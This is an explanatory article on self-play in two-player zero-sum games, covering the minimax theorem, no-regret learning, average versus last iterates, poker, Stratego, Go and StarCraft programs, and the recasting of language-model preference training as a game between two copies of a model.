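# Which assumptions of self-play break in language model alignment

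## What does self-play guarantee in a two-player game, and what does the guarantee need?

In self-play, a program trains with a copy or an earlier version of itself as its opponent or partner. The idea dates from the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved its evaluation of positions by playing itself. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea from Samuel through TD-Gammon, which taught itself backgammon to master level, to AlphaZero, a single algorithm that mastered chess, shogi and Go. Programs for poker, where players hide their cards, also learn by playing themselves, but they rely on different mathematics.

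Self-play owes its reputation partly to these successes and partly to theory. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, mathematicians have proved that certain kinds of self-play lead to a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. Since 2023 researchers have applied the same methods to the alignment of language models, which means training text-producing programs such as ChatGPT to answer as people would like. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, list this work alongside Go and poker, on the grounds that learning from human feedback can be modelled as a two-player game of the same kind. Whether the guarantee also applies there depends on what the proof assumes, and the proof is short enough to go through in full.

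### Rock-paper-scissors and the minimax theorem

A game in the mathematical sense has players, a set of moves for each, and a rule that gives every player a number, the payoff, once all have moved. In rock-paper-scissors the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0. The payoffs to the player who picks the row are:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
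| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other player gets the same numbers with the sign reversed, so the two payoffs always add up to zero. This makes the game zero-sum. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to some other fixed number. Subtracting half of that number from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

A policy gives the probability that a player will choose each possible move. In a longer game such as poker, it gives these probabilities for every situation the player can tell apart. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average, an opponent who always plays rock breaks even against this policy, one who always plays scissors loses 0.25 per round, and one who always plays paper wins 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the policy's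 exploitability is 0.25, which is how much more the best opponent gains against it than they would if both sides played perfectly. Only playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. When both players use that policy, neither can gain by changing only their own policy. A set of policies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose that one player has to announce a policy before the other chooses. If players could only pick single moves, the announcement would be fatal, since whoever announces rock meets paper. With probabilities the handicap disappears. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Write u(x, y) for the average payoff to player 1 when player 1 uses policy x and player 2 uses policy y. The minimax theorem then reads:

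maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y) = v

Player 1 announces first on the left and player 2 does on the right, but both give the same number v, the value of the game. In a symmetric game, where both players have the same moves and prospects, v is zero.

The theorem is why an equilibrium policy is safe. A policy that reaches the maximum on the left earns player 1 at least v on average, whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the policy in advance or has trained against it for years. Schmid and colleagues call this "perfect defence". They also point out that equilibria of these games are interchangeable, so if a player takes a policy from one equilibrium and the opponent takes a policy from another, the pair is still an equilibrium. This can fail outside zero-sum games. Everybody driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everybody driving on the right, but two drivers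 who each follow a different one will crash.

An equilibrium policy is safe, but it may not win much against a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability earns nothing on average, while always playing paper earns a point every round. In richer games, an equilibrium policy profits when the opponent blunders, but it does not adapt to exploit the opponent's weaknesses. It suits a player who knows nothing about the opponent and wants to guard against the worst case.

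### Why no-regret learners find an equilibrium

A program might look for such a policy through self-play by training each new version to beat the last one. In rock-paper-scissors, this cycles endlessly through rock, paper and scissors. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a sequence stops changing, it has reached an equilibrium, but also shows that it may never stop, even in games where both sides see everything. In the counterexample, one player's best responses are good enough against the opponent's actual play but include poor moves in positions that this play never reaches. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games with nothing hidden. The two statements are consistent only if the survey uses "self-play" to mean a more careful method than training each version to beat the last.

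The careful version rests on regret. After T rounds, a player's regret is the payoff that the best single fixed policy would have earned against the opponent's actual sequence of play, minus the payoff that the player did earn. A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Simple learners achieve this. The best known is multiplicative weights, which after every round multiplies the probability of each move by an exponential of that move's payoff and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

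new probability of a move ∝ old probability × exp(η × payoff of the move)

The number η is the step size. Moves that would have done well against the opponent's latest policy become more likely, and the others become less likely.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, analysed this rule for games with n moves and losses between 0 and 1. If the step size is chosen to suit the number of rounds, T, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed policy by at most √(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T. For three moves and a thousand rounds, that is about 0.05. The bound holds for any opponent, even one who knows the learner's policy when choosing their own each round, so it also holds when the opponent is learning by the same rule.

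Let two such learners play each other, with policies x₁, x₂, … for player 1 and y₁, y₂, … for player 2. Their total regrets after T rounds are

R₁ = maxₓ Σ u(x, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

R₂ = Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − minᵧ Σ u(xₜ, y)

Player 2 wants u to be small, which is why the second line has a minimum in it. Add the two lines. What the players really earned appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels:

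R₁ + R₂ = maxₓ Σ u(x, yₜ) − minᵧ Σ u(xₜ, y)

The payoff is an average over moves weighted by their probabilities, so playing x against each of y₁ to y_T in turn earns the same total as playing x for T rounds against their average ȳ. The same goes for x̄, the average of player 1's policies. Dividing by T gives

(R₁ + R₂) / T = [maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − v] + [v − minᵧ u(x̄, y)]

The brackets on the right contain the exploitability of ȳ and of x̄. Their sum equals the total regret per round, so any upper bound on the regrets also bounds how far the average policies are from equilibrium. If both learners are no-regret, that distance goes to zero. Freund and Schapire used a closely related argument to give a new proof of the minimax theorem, and Cai and colleagues extend the identity to networks of players whose payoffs sum to zero across all players.

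In a symmetric game, self-play needs only one learner. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves this by induction. If two copies of a learner start a round with the same policy, they face mirror-image payoffs and make the same update, so they also start the next round with the same policy. A single copy can therefore play against its own current policy, and its average policy over T rounds is within 2R/T of equilibrium, where R is the copy's regret. For large models, this saves considerable memory because only one copy has to be stored.

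### The average settles down and the current policy does not

The guarantee applies to the average policy, or average iterate, the mixture of all the policies the learner played during training. It does not apply to the last iterate, the policy the learner holds when training stops. The two can be very different, as a small calculation shows.

In this example, one copy of multiplicative weights plays itself at rock-paper-scissors with step size 1, starting from probabilities of 0.5 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 0.25 for scissors. Against this policy, rock earns 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(0), exp(0.25) and exp(−0.25) gives 0.5, 0.321 and 0.195, which rescale to 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19. Paper gains because it beats rock, which the starting policy plays too often. A few rounds later paper is the most likely move, so scissors starts to gain, and the policy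 keeps cycling. The table lists probabilities in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Current policy | Its exploitability | Average policy so far | Its exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.49, 0.32, 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.28, 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.21, 0.61, 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.39, 0.42, 0.19 | 0.20 |
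| 8 | 0.08, 0.35, 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.28, 0.45, 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.14, 0.10, 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 0.87, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.37, 0.27, 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 39 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.36, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.07 |

By round 15 the policy has completed one cycle and favours rock again, more strongly than before. By round 39 it has completed another and plays rock almost every time. An opponent who always plays paper beats the round-39 policy in 98 games out of 100. Someone who stopped training at that point would have done better to keep the round-1 policy than the final one.

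The outward drift doesn't depend on the starting point. The product of the three probabilities is largest, 1/27, when they are equal, and it shrinks as the policy shifts towards a single move. In rock-paper-scissors, the three moves' payoffs against any policy sum to zero, so the exponentials cancel in the product and only the rescaling changes it. The rescaling always divides by at least 1, because a policy earns zero against itself and the average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average. So every update shrinks the product and moves the policy outwards, unless the policy is at the centre, where it stays.

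Meanwhile the average moves slowly towards one third each. The regret is the running total of whichever move has done best, and every full circle adds about 1.5 points to it. But the circles get longer, 14 rounds for the first and about 24 for the second, so the regret per round falls. It falls slowly, and the general theorem doesn't cover a step size that stays at 1, because it needs steps that shrink as the number of rounds grows. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average still converges in games of the rock-paper-scissors family for a related method, gradient descent with large constant steps. The paper leaves the question open for other methods of the same type, including multiplicative weights.

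Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that play drifts away from a fully mixed equilibrium and towards the boundary even with decreasing steps, and they object to describing such learners as "converging to equilibrium". The drift gets worse when the players update on moves drawn at random from their policies, as real programs do. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, found that two such players with a fixed step size end up spending almost all their time on policies that put nearly all their probability on one move. In a rock-paper-scissors experiment in *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020), two copies of a no-regret learner named Exp3 oscillated around the equilibrium without reaching it. The same learner converges against an opponent who always plays the best response,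 because that opponent punishes mistakes harder than a copy does.

One option is to use the average policy, which is easy when the policy is a table of three probabilities. For a neural network it means storing many versions and drawing one at random before each game, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. Theorists have therefore looked for learning methods whose last policy converges. Cai and colleagues describe the usual fixes, such as counting the latest payoff twice or adding a term that pulls the policy towards a fixed point, and give a general way to turn the average policy of one learning process into the last policy of another. These remedies address the mismatch between the theorem and the final policy, but only if a developer uses a method that includes one.

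All of this assumes that each learner sees the exact payoff of every move after every round. Often it sees only a noisy payoff for the one move it tried. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average policy's distance from equilibrium can then still shrink like t^(−1/2) after t rounds, but the last policy's distance can shrink no faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of equilibrium takes ten thousand rounds for the average policy, but at least a million for the last policy in expectation, or a hundred million with high probability. The paper's new algorithm achieves t^(−1/2) for the last policy when each player also sees the opponent's move. This is normally the case when people compare two answers, since the algorithm picked both.

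Zero-mean noise in the payoff averages out and only slows convergence. If the payoff is wrong on average, the guarantees still hold, but the learner converges to an equilibrium of the wrong game.

Hait and colleagues also give a small example of why the learner has to try moves that look bad. In their three-move game, an opponent can exploit the third move, but only by a tiny, unknown amount. The learner can measure that amount only by playing the second move against the third, but the second move can lose a full point to an alert opponent. A learner that discards the second move early never finds out whether the third is safe. You can learn about a slot machine's lever by pulling it, but how exploitable a policy is in a game depends on moves that neither player may currently want to make.

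### Language models in the same terms

A language model is a policy in the same sense. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response and answers by drawing one. Each response is a move, so the model has far more than three moves to choose from.

The standard way to train such a policy on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model that can follow users' requests. They then collect comparisons, in which people pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that scores any response. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitating good examples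 and practising on tasks with checkable answers.

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a single score r, and the difference between two scores fixes the chance that people prefer one response to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88. Single scores rank all responses from worst to best, so they cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. The first score would have to be higher than the second, the second higher than the third, and the third higher than the first. Swamy and colleagues use this impossibility to argue for treating the task as a game.

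A model that trains on the score alone may wander off into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. KL is short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The training goal becomes the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets how tight the leash is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution in closed form:

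best probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(score / β)

This is the multiplicative weights formula again, with the reference model as the old policy and 1/β as the step size. Suppose the reference model gives one response 1% of the time, and that response scores two points more than every other. The trained model gives it about 7% of the time when β is 1, about 36% when β is 0.5, and almost always when β is 0.2.

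The judge is whatever decides which of two responses is better. It can be a group of people, a network trained on their choices, or another language model instructed to compare two texts. RLHF becomes a game when two policies compete, and each policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response.

### The six conditions

In rock-paper-scissors the conditions behind the guarantee hold so plainly that hardly anybody would think of writing them down. There are six:

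1. The rules stay fixed, and a program can simulate them as often as training requires.
2. The payoff is exact, so that what the learner maximises is the real result of the game and not an estimate with errors of its own.
3. There are two players, and whatever one of them gains the other loses.
4. The learner can try all the moves that matter, including those that look bad but would expose a weakness.
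5. The policy that people put to use is the one that the theorem describes, which for the classical results means the average and not the last.
6. Equilibrium play, safe against every opponent but not tailored to any, is what one wants from the program.

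## Does self-play deliver its guarantee even in Go and poker?

The self-play guarantee should hold in two-player games such as poker and Go if it holds anywhere. The rules never change, a computer can play millions of games a day, the winner is clear, and one player's win is the other's loss. People also want such a program to play an equilibrium strategy, because it has to face opponents it knows nothing about. If an opponent can still beat the program with little effort, the likely causes are that it never tried the important moves during training, or that the policy it uses is not the one the theorem describes.

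### Poker, where the best response can be computed

In heads-up limit hold'em, two players hold private cards and bet in fixed amounts. The game has about 319 trillion decision points, each a combination of visible cards and past bets at which a player has to act. Running a no-regret learner on complete policies is infeasible at this size, since even a toy version of poker with six cards and 288 decision points has more than 10^86 deterministic policies.

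Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, split the problem up by decision point. At each one, their program keeps a running total for each action, called the counterfactual regret. This is how much more the program would have earned by always taking that action there and otherwise playing as it did. When it next acts, it ignores actions with negative totals and chooses among the others in proportion to their totals. If folding stands at −3, calling at 2 and raising at 6, the program never folds, calls a quarter of the time and raises the rest.

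Each round counts in proportion to the probability that the cards and the opponent's bets would have led to this point if the program had always played to reach it. So the program keeps learning at points that its own policy currently avoids, as long as the opponent's policy gives some chance of reaching them.

The paper proves that the regret of the whole policy is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate points. If all of these shrink, so does the total, and the average policies of two such learners approach an equilibrium. The proof also gives a speed:

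regret per round ≤ payoff range × number of decision points × √(number of actions / number of rounds)

Bowling, Burch and colleagues applied a faster variant, CFR+, to the full game in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017, extended from a 2015 article). CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so an action that once looked bad can return as soon as it does well. The computation took 1,579 rounds over 68.5 days on 200 machines. With so few rounds and so many decision points, the general bound above is trillions of times the payoff range, so it gives no useful guarantee.

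To test how good the solution is, the team computed the best response to the final policy, which they named Cepheus. It wins only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand. Someone who played this best response without error for twelve hours a day over seventy years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

Cepheus is the last policy of the run, although the classical theorem applies to the average policy. Bowling and colleagues also computed an average policy, but discarded it because it was more exploitable. The proof behind CFR+ also had a gap. The program updates the two players in turn, so each player's regret refers to a slightly different pairing of policies, and the payoffs that should cancel when the regrets are added no longer do. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) explains that both players can then have zero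 regret while their policies are highly exploitable. The paper repaired the proof by showing that each update of CFR+ improves the policy. Cepheus's exploitability had already been measured, and that result did not depend on the proof.

Measuring exploitability also showed that match results say little about how much a program can lose in the worst case. Bowling and colleagues compared how much older poker programs lose to Cepheus with how much each would lose to the opponent that best exploits it, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

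| Program | Loses to Cepheus | Loses to its best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

The poker program Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris 2008 against a nearly perfect player, but an opponent that exploited each program as fully as possible would win almost twice as much from Hyperborean. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which let them model the cards more finely but gave up the guarantee.

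Poker without fixed bet sizes is too large to solve this way, so programs estimate the value of positions they can't work through. *DeepStack* (2017) bounds the exploitability of such a program by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with more rounds of computation and one proportional to the error in the value estimates. More computation with the same estimates doesn't remove the second term.

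### Stratego and the last policy

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways, so no computer can store a table of regrets for the game. A neural network has to replace the table, but averaging all the networks from a training run takes a lot of memory or introduces new errors. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) therefore designed their program, DeepNash, so that its last policy would converge.

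Their method, regularised Nash dynamics, changes the payoff. It picks a reference policy and charges each player for departing from it:

adjusted payoff = payoff − η log(own probability / own reference probability) + η log(opponent's probability / opponent's reference probability)

Each player's penalty for departing from the reference policy is added to the other player's reward, so the game stays zero-sum. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, this penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. It damps the cycling, and learning in the adjusted game settles on a single point. That point is not an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty pulls it toward the reference policy. The method therefore makes that point the new reference policy and repeats the process. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that the sequence of points converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

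In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the reference policy plays rock with probability 0.5 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each, and η is 0.5, the adjusted game settles at 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24 for rock, paper and scissors. This lowers the exploitability from 0.25 to 0.17. After four such steps the policy is 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, with an exploitability of 0.04. The policy spirals in towards the centre, rather than outwards as it did under plain multiplicative weights.

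In Stratego the proof no longer applies exactly, because a network only approximates each step. Perolat and colleagues did not measure how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium, since computing a best response to it is intractable. They also removed the policy's unlikely moves before play because these were often blunders. Their evidence is that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on an online server, reaching third place, and beat eight older programs in at least 97 per cent of games.

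Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, judge that DeepNash stayed below the best humans. Their own program, Ataraxos, starts with strong regularisation and large updates and reduces both during training. When they reduced the regularisation too fast, the policy lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt, and earned $100 for every win. The match is better evidence than a ladder rating that Ataraxos is hard to exploit, but twenty games are a small search for a best response.

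Regularisation of this kind may not be necessary for strong play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network by plain self-play on wins and losses in a strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. They used a running average of the network's parameters, which was consistently stronger than the latest network. This differs from the average policy in the theorem, so the evidence again comes from matches rather than a proof.

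### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Both players in Go can see the whole board, and programs are much further ahead of humans than in Stratego. KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone can download, learned by AlphaZero's method. A network suggests moves and estimates who will win, a search looks ahead from the current position, and the network then trains to match the search's choices and the results of games against itself. The number of visits, roughly the number of positions examined before a move, sets how much KataGo searches.

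Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary starts from a random network and learns much as KataGo did, except that it plays against the victim instead of itself and trains only on its own moves. When it looks ahead, it predicts the victim's replies using the victim's network. It can query that network but can't see its parameters, and it can only place stones or pass. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so it trains first against early versions of KataGo without search and moves on to stronger ones as it improves.

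The first adversary needed 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute to win 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. Because one could dismiss this as a quirk of scoring, Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely and trained another adversary.

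The new adversary found a flaw in KataGo's play itself. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its average payoff was about 0.95, almost what paper earns against a player who always chooses rock. Even when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

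Amateurs easily beat the adversary, although it beats a program that defeats professionals. Humans can also learn its attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

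KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence on newer networks and tried two other defences.

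One defence was to train the victim against the latest adversary, then train the adversary against the hardened victim, and repeat this for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. If the flaw came from having to recognise a large ring by combining local views, a transformer might avoid it.

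| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | trained to find a new kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | older adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | original adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

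Every defence made attacks harder, but none stopped them. The 91 per cent came from an attack without rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. The victim of the arms race could beat all the earlier adversaries it had played. But the fresh adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, beat it with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the victim. Search helped considerably in this case, and at 4,096 visits the same adversary won only 4 per cent of games. The transformer, which had reached the level of top humans when given enough search, was also vulnerable to rings.

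### Why strength against copies does not measure exploitability

A program's exploitability is the most that any opposing policy could gain against it. In self-play, the program trains only on positions reached by two copies of the same network. It may become very strong in those positions and still misjudge others badly, even as its win rate against older copies keeps rising.

KataGo's training rewards winning, and a copy of KataGo would also have gained from capturing rings, yet self-play never found the trick. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. The victim's confidence during the attack fits this explanation. If the network evaluates a ring as safe, the copy playing the other side does too, so it is unlikely to use fifty moves to surround the ring, and the games don't expose the error. The adversary started from a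 random network, which had not learned to evaluate rings as safe.

Missing experience can't be the whole explanation, though. The arms race supplied many games with rings, and the victim learned to handle the variants it met, but a slightly different ring beat it again. Humans see these variants as nearly the same and find them equally easy to defend against. In poker, counterfactual regret minimisation stores a separate total for each decision point, so what it learns at one point doesn't carry over to others, and it has to visit them all. A network doesn't have to visit every position because it generalises from those it has seen, but in Go it generalised wrongly. Tseng and colleagues' results rule out convolutional networks as the cause, but don't show whether the fault lies in AlphaZero's training method or in deep learning generally.

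A failed attack is weak evidence that a program can't be exploited. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trained a similar attacker against AlphaZero-style programs and found that it could exploit the Go program's handling of scoring at the end of the game. In chess it succeeded only against an early version. The paper explains that the attacker never won a game against later versions and so had nothing to learn from, which leaves open how exploitable they are. Of the games discussed here, only poker has a figure for the most that any attack could win.

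### What a league of opponents repairs

If copies make poor critics, developers can train other opponents to criticise. They had to do this early for StarCraft II, a real-time war game with hidden information. Its strategies beat one another in cycles, and a program that trains only against its latest self keeps forgetting how to beat earlier versions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that plain self-play produced a high rating, but that a program's worst win rate against its past versions averaged only 46 per cent. Training against past versions as well raised this to about 70 per cent.

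Fictitious self-play, an old method in which a player plays against a mixture of all its past policies, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if each new policy is a best response to the mixture. Nobody can compute that best response in StarCraft. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that fictitious self-play alone did not produce strong players. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an independent reimplementation, likewise found that its program kept beating its past versions without becoming robust.

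AlphaStar therefore trained in a league. Its main agents play themselves and past members of the league, most often those that still beat them. Main exploiters play only the current main agents and look for their weaknesses, even if the resulting strategy works against no one else. League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. Both kinds of exploiter occasionally go back to their starting network, which Vinyals and colleagues had trained on human games. The resets are meant to keep the league's strategies varied. In a smaller test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

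A main exploiter attacks the main agent's weaknesses as Wang and colleagues' adversary attacked KataGo's, but it does so during training, when the main agent can still learn from the defeat. It also reveals strategies that would never appear in games between copies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) analysed games among some 900 members of AlphaStar's league and found that circles of strategies began to appear only as the exploiters joined. A neat ranking among a program's own versions is therefore weak evidence that no circle exists.

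The training takes a lot of compute. The league ran twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and the exploiters in *TStarBot-X* needed more than ten days for a single training period. In the Go arms race, a small league with one exploiter, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. A league also repairs only the weaknesses its exploiters find in the time they have, and an exploiter that finds nothing may have stopped too soon, like the attacker in chess.

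AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, but it played anonymously, so opponents had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not measure how well it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player DeepMind consulted, said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

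## How is alignment turned into a game between two copies of a model?

Unlike poker or Go, a request to a language model has no rules and no way to win, so researchers who want to use self-play for alignment first have to define a game. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gave a definition that much of the later work adopted.

A prompt arrives, for example a request to summarise a news story. Two policies, π and π′, each write one response without seeing the other's. The judge compares the responses, and each policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response. If the judge stands for a population, P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. The payoff to π averages this over the responses that the two policies might give:

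P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

The game, called the preference game, then ends. Each prompt starts a new game, so the examples below look at a single prompt.

The judge has to choose one response or the other, so

P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1

Averaging doesn't change the sum, so the payoffs of the two policies also add up to 1, and the game is constant-sum. Swapping the players only swaps the payoffs, so the game is also symmetric and its value is 1/2. But the equation is an assumption about the judge, and a judge who favours whichever response comes first violates it. Averaging the verdicts over both orders restores it.

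With these properties in place, the minimax theorem applies. There is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π with the largest minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

Swamy and colleagues use the term "minimax winner" for the equilibrium policy of the preference game, and other papers use "von Neumann winner".

Both players are policies, in practice copies of the same model, and the user judges which one gives the better response. Unlike a poker opponent, the user loses nothing when either copy wins. The game is zero-sum only because preferring one response means not preferring the other, so it does not model a conflict between the system and its users.

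The self-play payoff doesn't measure how good the responses are, because two copies of a model each win half the time whether they write excellent summaries or nonsense. To track progress, developers have to compare the model with older versions or with a fixed outside model. After training, the model answers users without an opponent. If its policy is an exact equilibrium, the judge would still prefer responses from any other model or human expert over the policy's responses at most half the time on average.

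### A cycle of three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The judge prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent, and C to A 80 per cent. The table gives the probability that the row's response beats the column's, counting a response against itself as a tie.

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 20% | 46.7% |
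| B | 30% | 50% | 60% | 46.7% |
| C | 80% | 40% | 50% | 56.7% |

Any policy that always gives the same response will lose more often than it wins against some opponent. The best of these policies always answers C, and it still loses 60 per cent of the time to an opponent that always answers B.

To find the equilibrium, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. In a cycle like this one, all three must win exactly half the time against the mixture, or an opponent could profit by favouring the one that wins more. A leads B by 20 points over an even chance and trails C by 30, so 0.2b = 0.3c. B trails A by 20 points and leads C by 10, so 0.2a = 0.1c. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 1 : 3 : 2, which gives A 1/6, B 1/2 and C 1/3. The win rates against this mixture confirm it:

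- A: 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.5
- B: 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5
- C: 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5

The equilibrium gives B most often, although B's average is no better than A's. If B were less frequent, a player could gain by choosing C more often, because C has a large lead over A.

RLHF with a Bradley-Terry score gives a different result for the same judge. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting score reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. If the data compare all three equally often, C therefore gets the highest score, about 0.41 points above A and B, which tie. The fitted model predicts that C beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, but C actually beats A 80 per cent of the time and loses to B. A model trained to maximise this score will nearly always answer C.

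Which response scores highest also depends on which responses developers collect. If 80 per cent of the sampled responses are C, with 10 per cent each for A and B, B has the highest average win rate and so the highest score. If 80 per cent are B, A scores highest, and if 80 per cent are A, C does. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons from the newest model and refitting the score could cycle through the three responses indefinitely. Data from the equilibrium policy would give all three the same score, since each wins half the time against that policy's responses.

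A preference model avoids this. It takes both responses as input and predicts which one the judge will prefer, so ideally its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often either response appears in the data. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the model will still be more accurate for some responses than for others.

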